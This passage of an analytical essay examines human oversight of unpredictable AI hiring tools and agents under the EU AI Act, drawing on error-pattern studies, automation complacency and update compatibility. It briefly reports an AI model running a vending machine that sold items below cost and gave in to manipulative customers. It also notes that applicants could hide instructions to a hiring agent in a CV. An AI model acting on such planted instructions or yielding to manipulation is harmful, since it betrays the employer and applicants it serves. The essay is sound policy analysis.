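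These are early results from an artificial game. Each version had 25 workers, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who found the patterns hardest to learn. The workers also saw the result of every decision immediately, whereas a recruiter rarely finds out that someone she rejected would have done the job well. Without that feedback she may never discover the pattern in the AI's errors, so somebody has to tell her about it. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, noted that few earlier studies had compared different patterns of AI errors.

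### The same accuracy and eight times the work

The tool that ranks job applications can be used to calculate the effect of a recognisable error pattern. Suppose a recruiter has 1,000 applications and can choose between two tools, each of which misjudges 50 of them. The clustered tool makes 40 of its errors among the 100 applications that list foreign school grades, while the scattered tool spreads its errors evenly. In five hours the recruiter can read 100 applications at three minutes each, and she spots 90% of the errors in what she reads.

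| | Clustered tool | Scattered tool |
|---|---|---|
| Declared accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Errors among the 100 applications she reads | 40 | 5 |
| Errors she removes | 36 | 4.5 |
| Errors that remain | 14 | 45.5 |

She would have to read 800 applications, which takes 40 hours, to remove 36 errors from the scattered tool's results (800 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 36).

A recruiter who doesn't know about the pattern gains nothing from it. If she reads 100 of the clustered tool's applications at random, she will also remove about 4.5 errors.

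Some evidence suggests that AI agents with similar accuracy can differ in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation called READY, in which two systems differed by only 0.3 points in accuracy when working alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed a human review rate of 39.2% and the other 29.6%. The first therefore needed about a third more review, although the pattern of errors may not be the only reason.

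Checking can also do harm, because a reviewer sometimes overturns a correct verdict. Among 100 of the scattered tool's applications, 95 verdicts are right and 5 are wrong. If the recruiter corrects 90% of the wrong ones (4.5), she still makes the list worse overall if she overturns more than about 4.7% of the right ones (4.5 / 95). Among the 100 applications with foreign grades, the clustered tool gets only 60 right. If she again corrects 90% of the wrong verdicts (36 of 40), she does more good than harm unless she overturns more than 60% of the right ones (36 / 60). A reviewer therefore has to be far more careful to improve the scattered tool's results than the clustered tool's, which even a fairly careless reviewer can improve.

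This may help explain a result that *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites in criticizing the phrase "human in the loop". Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred studies and found that, on average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision tasks and rose in creative ones. Combining the two also lowered performance where the AI was better than the people, and raised it where the AI wasn't.

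Wilson and colleagues' suggestion that better models may therefore lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow, because a better model can improve the pair's decisions even when the pair does worse than the model alone. Suppose a recruiter working alone is right 85% of the time. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the pair reaches 88%, 3 points more than the recruiter alone. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the pair reaches 92%, 3 points less than the AI alone. Applicants are still better off with the second pair. The review shows, however, that adding a person to a strong system may not improve its decisions.

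### When a better version makes the team worse

What users have learned about a system can also become outdated when the system changes. In a related paper, also from 2019, Bansal and his colleagues found that replacing an AI with a more accurate one can make the team perform worse if the new version fails on cases that people had learned to trust. They proposed measuring an update's *backward compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right.

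Suppose the supplier of the clustered tool releases a new version with 97% accuracy. It now reads foreign grades well, but 27 of its 30 errors concern a group of 100 people with career breaks. Nobody tells the recruiter, so she keeps checking the foreign grades and finds no errors. All 30 errors remain, compared with 14 before the update. If the supplier had told her that most errors now involved people with career breaks, she would have removed about 24 and left about 6.

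The compatibility score might not have alerted anyone. If the old version had judged all 30 of these applications correctly, the new one would still agree with it on 920 of the 950 that the old version got right, a score of about 97%. The score measures how many cases got worse but not whether they share a feature, which the recruiter needs to know.

### Can people learn a language model's errors?

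Developers could describe a model's weaknesses to its users. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposed telling users how a system performs on particular subgroups of cases. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) tested a similar approach with language models. People learned descriptions of a model's failure patterns and then tried to predict which questions it would get wrong. Their predictions improved in 10 subjects and got worse in 4.

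The declines probably occurred because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't clearly fit. Similarly, a recruiter warned about foreign grades might distrust the tool's score for anyone with a foreign name, including applicants whose grades it had read correctly. A vague warning could therefore add errors, and possibly discrimination.

Knowing where a system fails can be more useful than catching its mistakes one by one. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) reports a study in which people played a combat game with an AI that the researchers had sabotaged. One version stopped attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood this could prevent the failure by luring enemies out of that corner. Likewise, an employer that knows its hiring tool misreads foreign grades could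 ask applicants to convert them to a standard scale.

Understanding how a system works seems less helpful than knowing where it fails. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. The researchers told some of them how the system worked and others what it did. The first group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Perhaps the explanation made the assistant seem more trustworthy without helping anyone spot a bad sentence.

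People may also not notice that their checks are failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* summarises a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible sign, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. A recruiter who checks that every application has a score and a few lines of reasons is running a similar kind of check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging answers with help from an AI, which likewise found it difficult to give useful help to judges who know that the AI is usually but not always right.

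Errors make people rely on a tool less, but the effect may be small. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

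The average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Under the bidding rules, someone who doesn't mind risk should bid 50 cents multiplied by the chance of success. If the participants had bid this way and expected the tool to do as well for them as it had in the demonstration, the bids would have been about 45, 35 and 25 cents. The participants were probably somewhat cautious about risk, and having to write their own prompts may have lowered their expectations from the start. Even so, their bids fell by only 6 cents between one error and five, much less than the 20 cents this calculation predicts.

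Where the errors occurred made little difference. People who had seen the tool fail on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents, compared with 25 for those who had seen it fail on hard ones, and the gap wasn't statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that both patterns were about equally easy to notice. They argue that people can comfortably use a tool that fails in unfamiliar ways if they clearly understand what it can do, as they do with calculators. The experiment measured how much people relied on the tool, not whether they caught its mistakes, so it only partly answers the question about oversight.

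### Why steady automation breeds inattention

An older line of research on pilots complicates the reasonable conclusion that the most predictable system is the easiest to supervise. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunctions the automation missed.

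The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the automation's failures than the others did.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what was probably the first of the two experiments, with 24 of the participants. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments. The highly reliable automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) and the less reliable automation 9 (56.25%), leaving two or seven for the operator. In the group with varying automation, operators' detection rate rose quickly and exceeded 80% after the fourth block. In the constant group it stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant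 group improved but still didn't catch up.

The researchers had expected this. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that the attitude hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Operators whose automation kept changing could not settle into one view of it.

In the experiment's constant group, operators' monitoring did not differ significantly whether the automation caught 56% or 87.5% of malfunctions. They stopped watching closely even when it missed nearly half of them, so its consistency seems to have mattered more than its accuracy. Article 15's requirement of consistent performance may therefore make human oversight harder.

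Workload mattered too. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was watching the gauges detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A recruiter who checks rankings between phone calls is more at risk of complacency than one with no other tasks.

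### How both findings can hold

Bansal's group varied how easily people could tell which cases the AI would get wrong, while Parasuraman's group varied whether the failure rate stayed constant over time. None of the operators in Parasuraman's experiments could predict the next failure.

The simulator results therefore count against a strong version of the weapons argument. Operators with varying automation caught more than 80% of failures they could not have anticipated, with only ten seconds to respond to each. They could do this because a malfunction was visible as a pointer drifting away from the middle of its gauge, and training had taught them what normal looked like.

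An unfairly low score doesn't look obviously wrong, and a civilian lorry may look like a military one on a sensor. The overseer then needs another reason to look more closely, and knowing where the system tends to fail gives her one.

Knowing where a tool's errors cluster can make up for a lot of inattention. If the recruiter spots only 11% of the errors in the clustered tool's 100 applications with foreign grades, she still removes about 4.5 errors, as many as an attentive colleague removes from 100 of the scattered tool's applications.

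She may then stop looking for errors in the other 900 applications, even though the clustered tool still makes 10 errors among them. New errors can also appear there without warning, which Tan et al. call *silent reliability degradation*. Operators have to infer the change from a few partly random errors while they carry on with their work.

This evidence does not justify making a tool erratic on purpose. Automation whose reliability varied kept people alert in a simulator, but in hiring the extra errors would harm applicants.

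### How could anyone test whether oversight works?

Langer and colleagues expect oversight to be much harder to test than accuracy. They describe possible methods ranging from simple checklists to full experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer knows about automation bias, has been trained on the system's limits and has a stop button.

An employer could meet all three conditions and still have poor oversight. The operators in the 1992 report knew, because the researchers had told them, that the automation wasn't completely reliable and that they had to supervise it, but the constant group still missed many of its failures. The researchers had also told them to concentrate on their other tasks, as a busy employer might. The people writing cover letters understood their assistant better but let more errors through. The overseers of the coding agent were confident, so if asked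 whether they felt in control, they would have given a misleading answer.

Langer and colleagues propose experiments in which researchers would record whether overseers detect errors and whether they intervene and override correctly. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different kinds of explanation, to see which helps most.

An employer could plant known errors in the hiring tool's ranking and count how many the recruiter finds. The employer would need to plant a fairly large number of errors. If she finds 18 out of 20, her measured rate is 90%, but her true rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 99%. If she finds 180 out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 86% to 94%.

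The earlier studies suggest some conditions for a useful test:

- It should last long enough. In the 1992 experiment, the two groups didn't differ significantly in the first ten minutes, so a short test would have missed the complacency.
- The recruiter should have her usual workload, since people who only had to watch the gauges did well in every condition.
- The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. If they all concern foreign grades, a recruiter who has read the warning will score better than she would on the rest of the list.
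- Someone should count the correct verdicts she overturns as well as the errors she catches.

*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* proposes another measure, *error predictability*, which is how well people can tell in advance which cases the model will get wrong. This is closer to the ICRC's premise than a count of caught errors. It also helps separate two causes of failure, because a recruiter who predicts the tool's mistakes well but misses them in practice probably needs more time, whereas one who can't predict them needs better information. The measure is limited, though, since the flight simulator's operators would have failed a prediction test, yet many still caught most of the malfunctions.

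Such experiments are slow and expensive, and they need people trained in psychology or user research, whom a small company may not have. They also have to suit the job, since overseeing a car requires sustained attention, while a recruiter may need training in ethical judgement. Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements have no agreed right answer. Fairness has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so testers may disagree about which rankings are errors.

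As a compromise, they suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear. This would save money but could miss the worst cases. An employer with trained, confident recruiters and a working override button would clearly pass the checklist, so nobody would measure how many errors those recruiters catch. Running the experiment on a random sample of the employers that pass is one way to find out.

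Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify it afterwards as the best possible. They also leave open how often to repeat a test, for example after an update or a change of staff. Updates seem to matter a great deal, since in the arithmetic for the 97% tool, a recruiter who had removed 36 errors from the old version removed none from the new one.

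## What must builders and users of non-deterministic systems do, and what gap remains?

The software firm that sells the hiring tool and the employer that uses it could act on most of the experiments' findings. They could measure how much the scores vary, warn recruiters where errors cluster, and check whether recruiters catch those errors. The AI Act will require only part of this when its high-risk rules start to apply to recruitment in December 2027. The table separates the duties stated in the Act from steps that are only sensible ways to comply.

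| Step | Who | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test the tool against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand | Software firm | Yes, under Article 9 |
| Count how often the verdict changes between runs | Software firm | Only if "consistently" covers repeated runs |
| Declare accuracy and the known circumstances that reduce it | Software firm | Yes, under Articles 13 and 15 |
| State how much the scores vary | Software firm | Only if recruiters need it to interpret the scores |
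| Agree in writing with the model's supplier on information and access | Software firm and supplier | Yes, under Article 25(4) |
| Keep one model version until the next passes the tests | Software firm | No, but sensible |
| Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Software firm | Yes, under Article 43(4) |
| Follow the instructions, assign competent overseers and monitor the tool | Employer | Yes, under Article 26 |
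| Suspend the tool and report it when it may present a risk | Employer | Yes, under Article 26(5) |
| Score some applications twice as a check | Employer | Only if the instructions ask for it |
| Plant known errors to test the recruiter | Employer | No, but sensible |

### Purpose, tests and disclosure

The firm has to define the tool's intended purpose, because Article 9 requires test results to be judged against it. The Act doesn't require a narrow purpose, but a firm that sells its tool for "ranking job applications" would have to show that it works for pilots, lawyers and nurses. If the firm sells it only for nursing posts, it can test the tool on nursing applications, and a hospital can then rely on the declared 4%.

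A recruitment tool stays in the high-risk category even if its purpose is narrow. Limiting the purpose matters more for companies that sell general assistants. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider limits the purpose and excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if those materials suggest that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

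If the chatbot's provider excludes such uses and an employer uses it to rank applicants anyway, the employer may become the provider. Article 25 gives that role to anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that pastes applications into the chatbot for ranking could therefore have to test it, document it and make it fit for oversight.

In July 2026 the European Union's Digital Omnibus strengthened the position of these new providers by requiring the original provider to give them technical documentation and access for testing, and to inform them about "known limitations and failure modes". This is about as close as the Act comes to explicitly requiring that failures be foreseeable. However, the duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A cautious chatbot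 company will do that, so the employer that knows least about the model may have no right to learn how it fails.

The firm that builds a hiring tool also has to decide how many times to repeat each test. Suppose the tool reaches a different verdict on an application in 10% of runs. Five runs will all agree about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵), making the verdict look stable, but twenty runs will all agree only about 12% of the time. To save money, the firm could run all 1,000 test applications five times, then run only the 100 closest to the cut-off another 15 times, since a small change in score is most likely to change the verdict there. That would take 6,500 runs, compared with 20,000 for running every application 20 times.

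The results are of little use to a recruiter unless the firm turns them into advice. With the standard deviation of 4 points assumed for Anna and Ben, and no other information about two applicants, she can be 95% confident that the higher scorer really has the higher average only if the gap is about 9 points:

1.645 × 4√2 ≈ 9.3

If the tool averages five runs for each score, a gap of about 4 points is enough to rank one applicant above another. The instructions could include a rule that the recruiter should treat smaller gaps as ties, or the screen could show tied applicants side by side. The Act doesn't specify either measure, but both would help the firm show that recruiters can "correctly interpret" the output, as Article 14(4)(c) requires.

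### When a model update becomes a new product

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a system meets the high-risk requirements. Article 3(23) defines a *substantial modification* as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the intended purpose. The provider must then carry out a new assessment. *Update Opacity* (2026), which sorts changes to high-risk systems by their legal consequences, treats an unplanned change as substantial only if it affects compliance. Changes that a provider has determined in advance for a system that keeps learning are treated separately.

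Suppose the supplier of the language model replaces it with a newer version. The hiring firm has changed nothing, but the definition refers to a change to the system and doesn't require the provider to have made it. If the tool's error rate then rises from 4% to 6%, the declared accuracy is wrong and compliance is in doubt.

An improvement can cause the same problem. In the earlier example, a tool's accuracy rose to 97% while its errors moved from foreign grades to career breaks. Its instructions would now be misleading, and recruiters would no longer understand its limitations. Under the definition of substantial modification, a firm could argue that none took place because correcting the instructions keeps the tool compliant. An authority could use the same definition to answer that the change had already affected compliance before the correction.

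The firm can avoid most of this dispute by describing in its first assessment which updates it expects, which tests each must pass and how it will revise the warnings. Stating only that "the model may change" would probably not be enough, because *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats adaptive behaviour as planned only if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks.

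The firm also needs a way to detect updates that its supplier hasn't announced. It could score the same 500 applications every month. A tool with a random 4% error rate makes about 20 mistakes on them, with roughly a 3% chance of 29 or more even if nothing has changed. Over twelve monthly checks, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 31% (1 − 0.97¹²). So if the tool makes 29 or more mistakes, the firm should test it again before concluding that it has changed.

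In most cases nobody outside the firm reviews these decisions before the product goes on sale. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act relies mainly on providers to assess their own conformity. A firm also has a commercial reason to find that an update was minor.

### What the employer must do

Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. The employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must use and monitor the tool according to the instructions. To the extent that it controls the input data, it must ensure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose. It must also tell applicants that they are subject to a high-risk system.

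If the employer has reason to consider that the tool may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority "without undue delay", and suspend use. A recruiter who notices that women with career breaks keep scoring low would have such a reason. It is less clear whether she would if she noticed only that the same application scored 71 and then 78, since random variation doesn't single out any group. An applicant who lost an interview because of that variation might still call it unequal treatment.

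The suspension rule depends on what the employer notices. The employer must monitor the system only on the basis of the instructions, so if it never scores an application twice, it may never learn that scores vary or have a reason to stop using the system. The software firm can solve this by adding a check to the instructions, for example by telling employers to score 50 applications twice each month and report the result if more than a stated number of verdicts change. Article 26(1) would then require the employer to take measures to follow that instruction. A firm may hesitate, though, because customers prefer products that don't give them extra work.

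Gardhouse and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that deployers need not implement the provider's oversight measures, because the duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight arrangements and the monitoring rule requires only passive observation. This seems too strong. Article 13 makes the oversight measures part of the instructions, and Article 26(3) refers to the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures". That phrase would make little sense if implementation were optional. But they are right that the Act gives very little guidance on how much staff time or checking is enough, which often determines whether oversight works.

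The employer must also keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them. Logs matter more for a non-deterministic tool than for a repeatable one, because scoring a rejected applicant again may produce a different result, and only the log can show her original score. If the log also records the model version and settings, an investigator can tell whether chance or an update explains the difference. But if she complains in the seventh month, the employer may already have deleted the log.

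### Providers of general-purpose models

Article 14 binds providers of high-risk AI systems. The company that supplies the language model inside the hiring tool is legally the provider of a general-purpose AI model, so Article 14 gives it no duty. Nannini and colleagues note that such a product has two regulated parts, the model and the system, often with a different company responsible for each.

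Article 53 requires model providers to give firms that build on their models a "good understanding" of the models' capabilities and limitations. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified. A provider could disclose that its model performs well on many tasks and add a few general caveats, but a recruiter could not learn from this how often the model changes its verdict on a CV. The firm building on the model would have few formal means of demanding more.

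Companies that provide the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, must also evaluate those models and reduce the risk. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how. Gardhouse and colleagues counted 24 model providers that had signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta refused.

The code is strict about some kinds of unpredictability. On their account, it requires every signatory to assess four risks: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evaluations must be open-ended, try to bring out unexpected abilities, and cover how the model behaves when connected to tools. Signatories must also leave a safety margin for what they don't know. If the risk is unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it.

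Ordinary inconsistency isn't on that list. A model that scores the same application 71 and then 78 doesn't threaten the EU as a whole, so the code gives its supplier no particular reason to fix it. Gardhouse and colleagues find little practical guidance about oversight in the code, even on loss of control. The code lists a model's ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, but it doesn't discuss model-level emergency stops or specific ways to control agents.

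This division of duties is partly reasonable. The supplier doesn't know whether customers will use its model to write poems or rank nurses, and only the hiring firm can test the finished tool. But the supplier controls the servers, which Horace He found to be the main source of variation at temperature zero, and it usually decides when to replace the model.

The written agreement required by Article 25(4) is the hiring firm's best chance to close this gap. As the European Union reworded it in 2026, the paragraph requires the supplier and the firm to specify the information, technical access and help that the firm needs "to fully comply". Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. The paragraph doesn't mention notice of updates or figures on variation, though a firm could reasonably ask for both. It is doubtful that a small firm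 could get them from one of the largest AI companies.

### Can an AI agent with drifting behaviour comply?

The Act's definition of an AI system covers AI agents, though the Act never mentions them. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment agents as high-risk. These agents may screen CVs, rank candidates, book interviews and draft rejection emails. When Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, the Commission's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents.

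They reach the firmest conclusion in recent legal analysis, that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot meet the Act's requirements. They distinguish among three ways in which an agent's behaviour can change:

- **Planned adaptation.** The agent picks from a documented set of tools or uses what it has read earlier in the same session. This isn't a substantial modification if the provider tested and documented it.
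- **Continued learning.** The agent's model changes as it learns from use. This may be a substantial modification if the provider didn't plan for it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent finds new ways to use its tools, or its stored memories gradually shift how it behaves, although nobody planned the change.

A hiring agent might, for instance, record that a manager rejected three applicants from one university and begin to rank its graduates lower, though no engineer has altered the software. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's general guidance on product rules doesn't fit this case because it assumes a distinct event, such as a software patch, after which the maker assesses the product again. The agent changes a little with every manager's decision.

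They argue that a provider must be able to show that the system remains within the limits the provider assessed. A provider that can't detect drift can't show this, and so fails the requirements on logging, oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after release. They add that without a replayable record of the agent's tools, memory and rules, "drift and variance become indistinguishable". The firm with 500 reference applications faced a simple version of this problem. An agent that remembers past cases makes it harder, because no two runs start from the same state.

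The argument is convincing about monitoring, since a provider that can't tell whether its product has changed can hardly check whether it still complies. It is weaker on accuracy and oversight, because the Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy and "proportionate" oversight measures, and a court might accept less than full traceability. Nannini and colleagues were also premature in calling this the current legal position, because the high-risk requirements for recruitment don't apply until December 2027.

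Their conclusion is also limited to drift that nobody can trace, and they describe a way to trace it: regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, comparison with the behaviour the provider first assessed, and an automatic alarm when the difference passes a threshold. They concede that mature methods for evaluating agents don't yet exist. On this reading, an agent could behave quite erratically and still comply if its maker had measured this behaviour and found the risk acceptable.

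Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's concepts fit agents, even when the agents' behaviour is traceable. Accuracy requires a correct answer to compare with, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, for example, has to balance aims that reasonable people disagree about. In practice, people measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness, so it has the same problem. Robustness suits agents better, but Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act interprets it too narrowly, as protection against technical faults.

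They illustrate the difficulty with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine in 2025. It found suppliers and stocked what people asked for, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who pushed for them. A later version did better at Anthropic but lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console when it ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*. Gardhouse and colleagues say the researchers couldn't have foreseen the tricks customers would use. These models are now old and the customers were trying to fool them, but job applicants also have a reason to try, and one could hide instructions to the agent in a CV.

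They are also sceptical about Article 14's stop button, because they think a shutdown mechanism works only if its designers know beforehand which events should trigger it. That is true of an automatic shutdown, but a person can press a button in response to something she never expected. However, she may notice the problem only after an agent has sent 300 emails.

Other work is more optimistic. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) matches the features of a proposed agent design to the abilities overseers must have under Article 14(4). For example, it links the ability to inspect an agent with the duty to enable people to understand and monitor it. It finds the design compatible with the article at first sight, but leaves open who should be responsible for this oversight. Under Article 25, responsibility can shift during use, because an employer that substantially modifies the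 agent becomes its provider.

### Reasons not to carry the weapons argument over

The ICRC's argument starts from the attacker's duty to judge a strike before activating the weapon. The AI Act places no equivalent duty on the recruiter, who can change the ranking before anyone receives a letter. The employer can also reconsider a rejected applicant later, but nobody can undo a strike.

Neither advantage is guaranteed. If the tool sends rejections automatically, nobody reviews them in time. Rejected applicants also seldom learn why, and the job may be filled by the time anyone discovers a fault.

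The structure of civilian decision systems also counts against a direct transfer. Wilson and colleagues contrast them with robots, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends commands back to the machine, and a supervisor can join that loop. They argue that a decision system has no such return path, so it is misleading to describe a human as "in the loop". If they are right, a recruiter's work has very little in common with the ICRC's model of an operator who watches a weapon and calls off its attack.

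The same analysis gives a reason to apply some of the reasoning about weapons to civilian systems. Wilson and colleagues cite three problems that the philosopher Linda Eggert found in the idea of meaningful human control over lethal systems. The problems concern compliance, dignity and responsibility, and Wilson and colleagues recognise all three in health care, finance, vehicles and aviation. For example, an applicant who can't find out who decided against her has a responsibility problem, even though the harm is far smaller than in war.

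Separate duties for accuracy and oversight are easier to test. A tester can compare an error rate with a threshold and check whether a recruiter has the power and information to overrule a score. It is much harder to test whether "the user can adequately anticipate the effects", as the diplomats in Geneva discovered when they tried to agree on wording. Merging the two duties into one broad demand for predictability could leave providers with a vaguer rule that authorities seldom enforce.

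Because the tests are separate, a product can pass each one without anyone having checked whether the recruiter could find its mistakes. A defender of the Act can reply that Article 9(4) requires providers to consider the combined effect of the requirements, and that Article 9(5) requires an acceptable remaining risk, so a careful provider would have to count the errors that the recruiter is likely to miss. That is probably the best reading of the text, but no provision says so plainly, and the software firm would be judging its own work. The flight simulator studies support the defender only a little, because the unpredicted failures that people caught there were visible on a gauge.

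### Reasons to carry it over

Agents weaken the strongest objection because they can act before anyone reviews their decisions. A hiring agent that writes to applicants is in some ways closer to an activated weapon than to a tool that only ranks them. The person in charge sets the goal and the conditions, and the system then decides when to act and on whom.

The usual answer is to make the agent wait for approval. Nannini and colleagues argue that reviewing an agent's actions afterwards is not enough if the risk left by an irreversible action would be unacceptable. In that case, people need to confirm the action first or have a way to undo it. Nannini and colleagues also suggest limiting the delay by holding back only the steps that depend on the approval. The agent could go on checking diplomas while its rejection emails wait for a recruiter's approval.

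Approval can easily become a formality, though. If the recruiter spends 20 seconds on each of 400 rejections, she finishes in a little over two hours, compared with the 20 hours she needs to read every application. Gardhouse and colleagues observe that effective oversight can remove the benefit people bought an agent for. Employers will therefore be tempted to settle for the 20-second review.

The other reason is that the Act contains no general ban on systems whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which the ICRC wants for weapons. It prohibits particular practices instead. In the 2026 Digital Omnibus, for example, the European Union added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, including systems not intended for this if such images are "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and adequate safeguards are missing. The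 legislators acted because the harm was predictable, whereas the ICRC objects to weapons with unpredictable effects.

Copying the ICRC's ban into civilian law would be a mistake. A strict reading could exclude most products that use large language models, including many that can do nothing worse than produce a badly worded sentence. Copying the ban would also ignore the ICRC's reasoning, which depends on lethal force and the rules on attacks.

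The case for a narrower version is stronger. It would cover only systems that make consequential decisions about people, act before anyone can check them, and have effects nobody can anticipate or easily reverse. Very few people would want an employer, a bank or a welfare office to use such a system. The Act's rules on risk, oversight and accuracy probably already make most of these systems unlawful, but an authority would have to combine several vague provisions to prove this in each case.

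### Limits on tasks, time and reach

The ICRC's operational constraints on weapons limit what can go wrong, whatever the software does. The same approach suits hiring agents and needs no new technology.

*Tasks* are the simplest thing to limit. The employer can let the agent rank applicants and book interviews but not reject anyone. The employer has to enforce this limit outside the model. Nannini and colleagues point out that a model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files", but an agent can't use a delete function it has no access to. Similarly, a hiring agent without access to outgoing email can't send a rejection.

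Spain's data protection authority offers a rule of thumb for deciding where such limits belong. Its February 2026 guidance, as Nannini and colleagues describe it, is that an agent shouldn't combine three things without human oversight: handling untrusted input, accessing sensitive data, and taking autonomous action that affects individuals. A hiring agent does all three if it reads documents written by strangers, sees their personal details, and sends rejections by itself. The easiest remedy is usually to stop it from sending rejections on its own, because it can't rank applicants without reading their applications.

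Limits on *time* can serve two purposes. An employer can wipe the agent's memory after each vacancy, so that one manager's preferences don't influence the next search. It can also hold every rejection for a week before sending it, so that a recruiter who discovers a fault on Wednesday can still reverse the agent's rejections from Monday.

Limits on *reach* cap the damage from faults that nobody has foreseen. Suppose an agent handles 400 job applications a day, an update makes it wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and nobody notices for five days. It will have wrongly rejected 200 people. If the employer had limited the agent to 50 applications a day and left the rest to recruiters, it would have wrongly rejected 25.

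These limits don't reveal errors. An agent that ranks women slightly too low will do so in every batch of 50, and a daily cap only slows the harm. Finding such consistent errors still requires tests and comparisons between groups. The ICRC holds that operational constraints alone are generally not enough for weapons either. They are still likely to achieve more in hiring, where a week's delay does little harm and an employer can often reverse a decision that hasn't yet gone out.

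The Act supports such limits without naming them. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and Article 9(5) puts reducing risk by design ahead of warnings. A provider could build the limits in or prescribe them in its instructions, which the employer would then have to follow. But no article sets how many people an agent may reject before someone checks, or forbids an employer to let it act when nobody can anticipate the result. The July draft in Geneva had a prohibition like the latter for weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. The Commission could partly provide a civilian equivalent in its planned guidelines on the high-risk requirements, by stating that an irreversible action about a person calls for either a check beforehand or a fixed limit on how often the system may take it.
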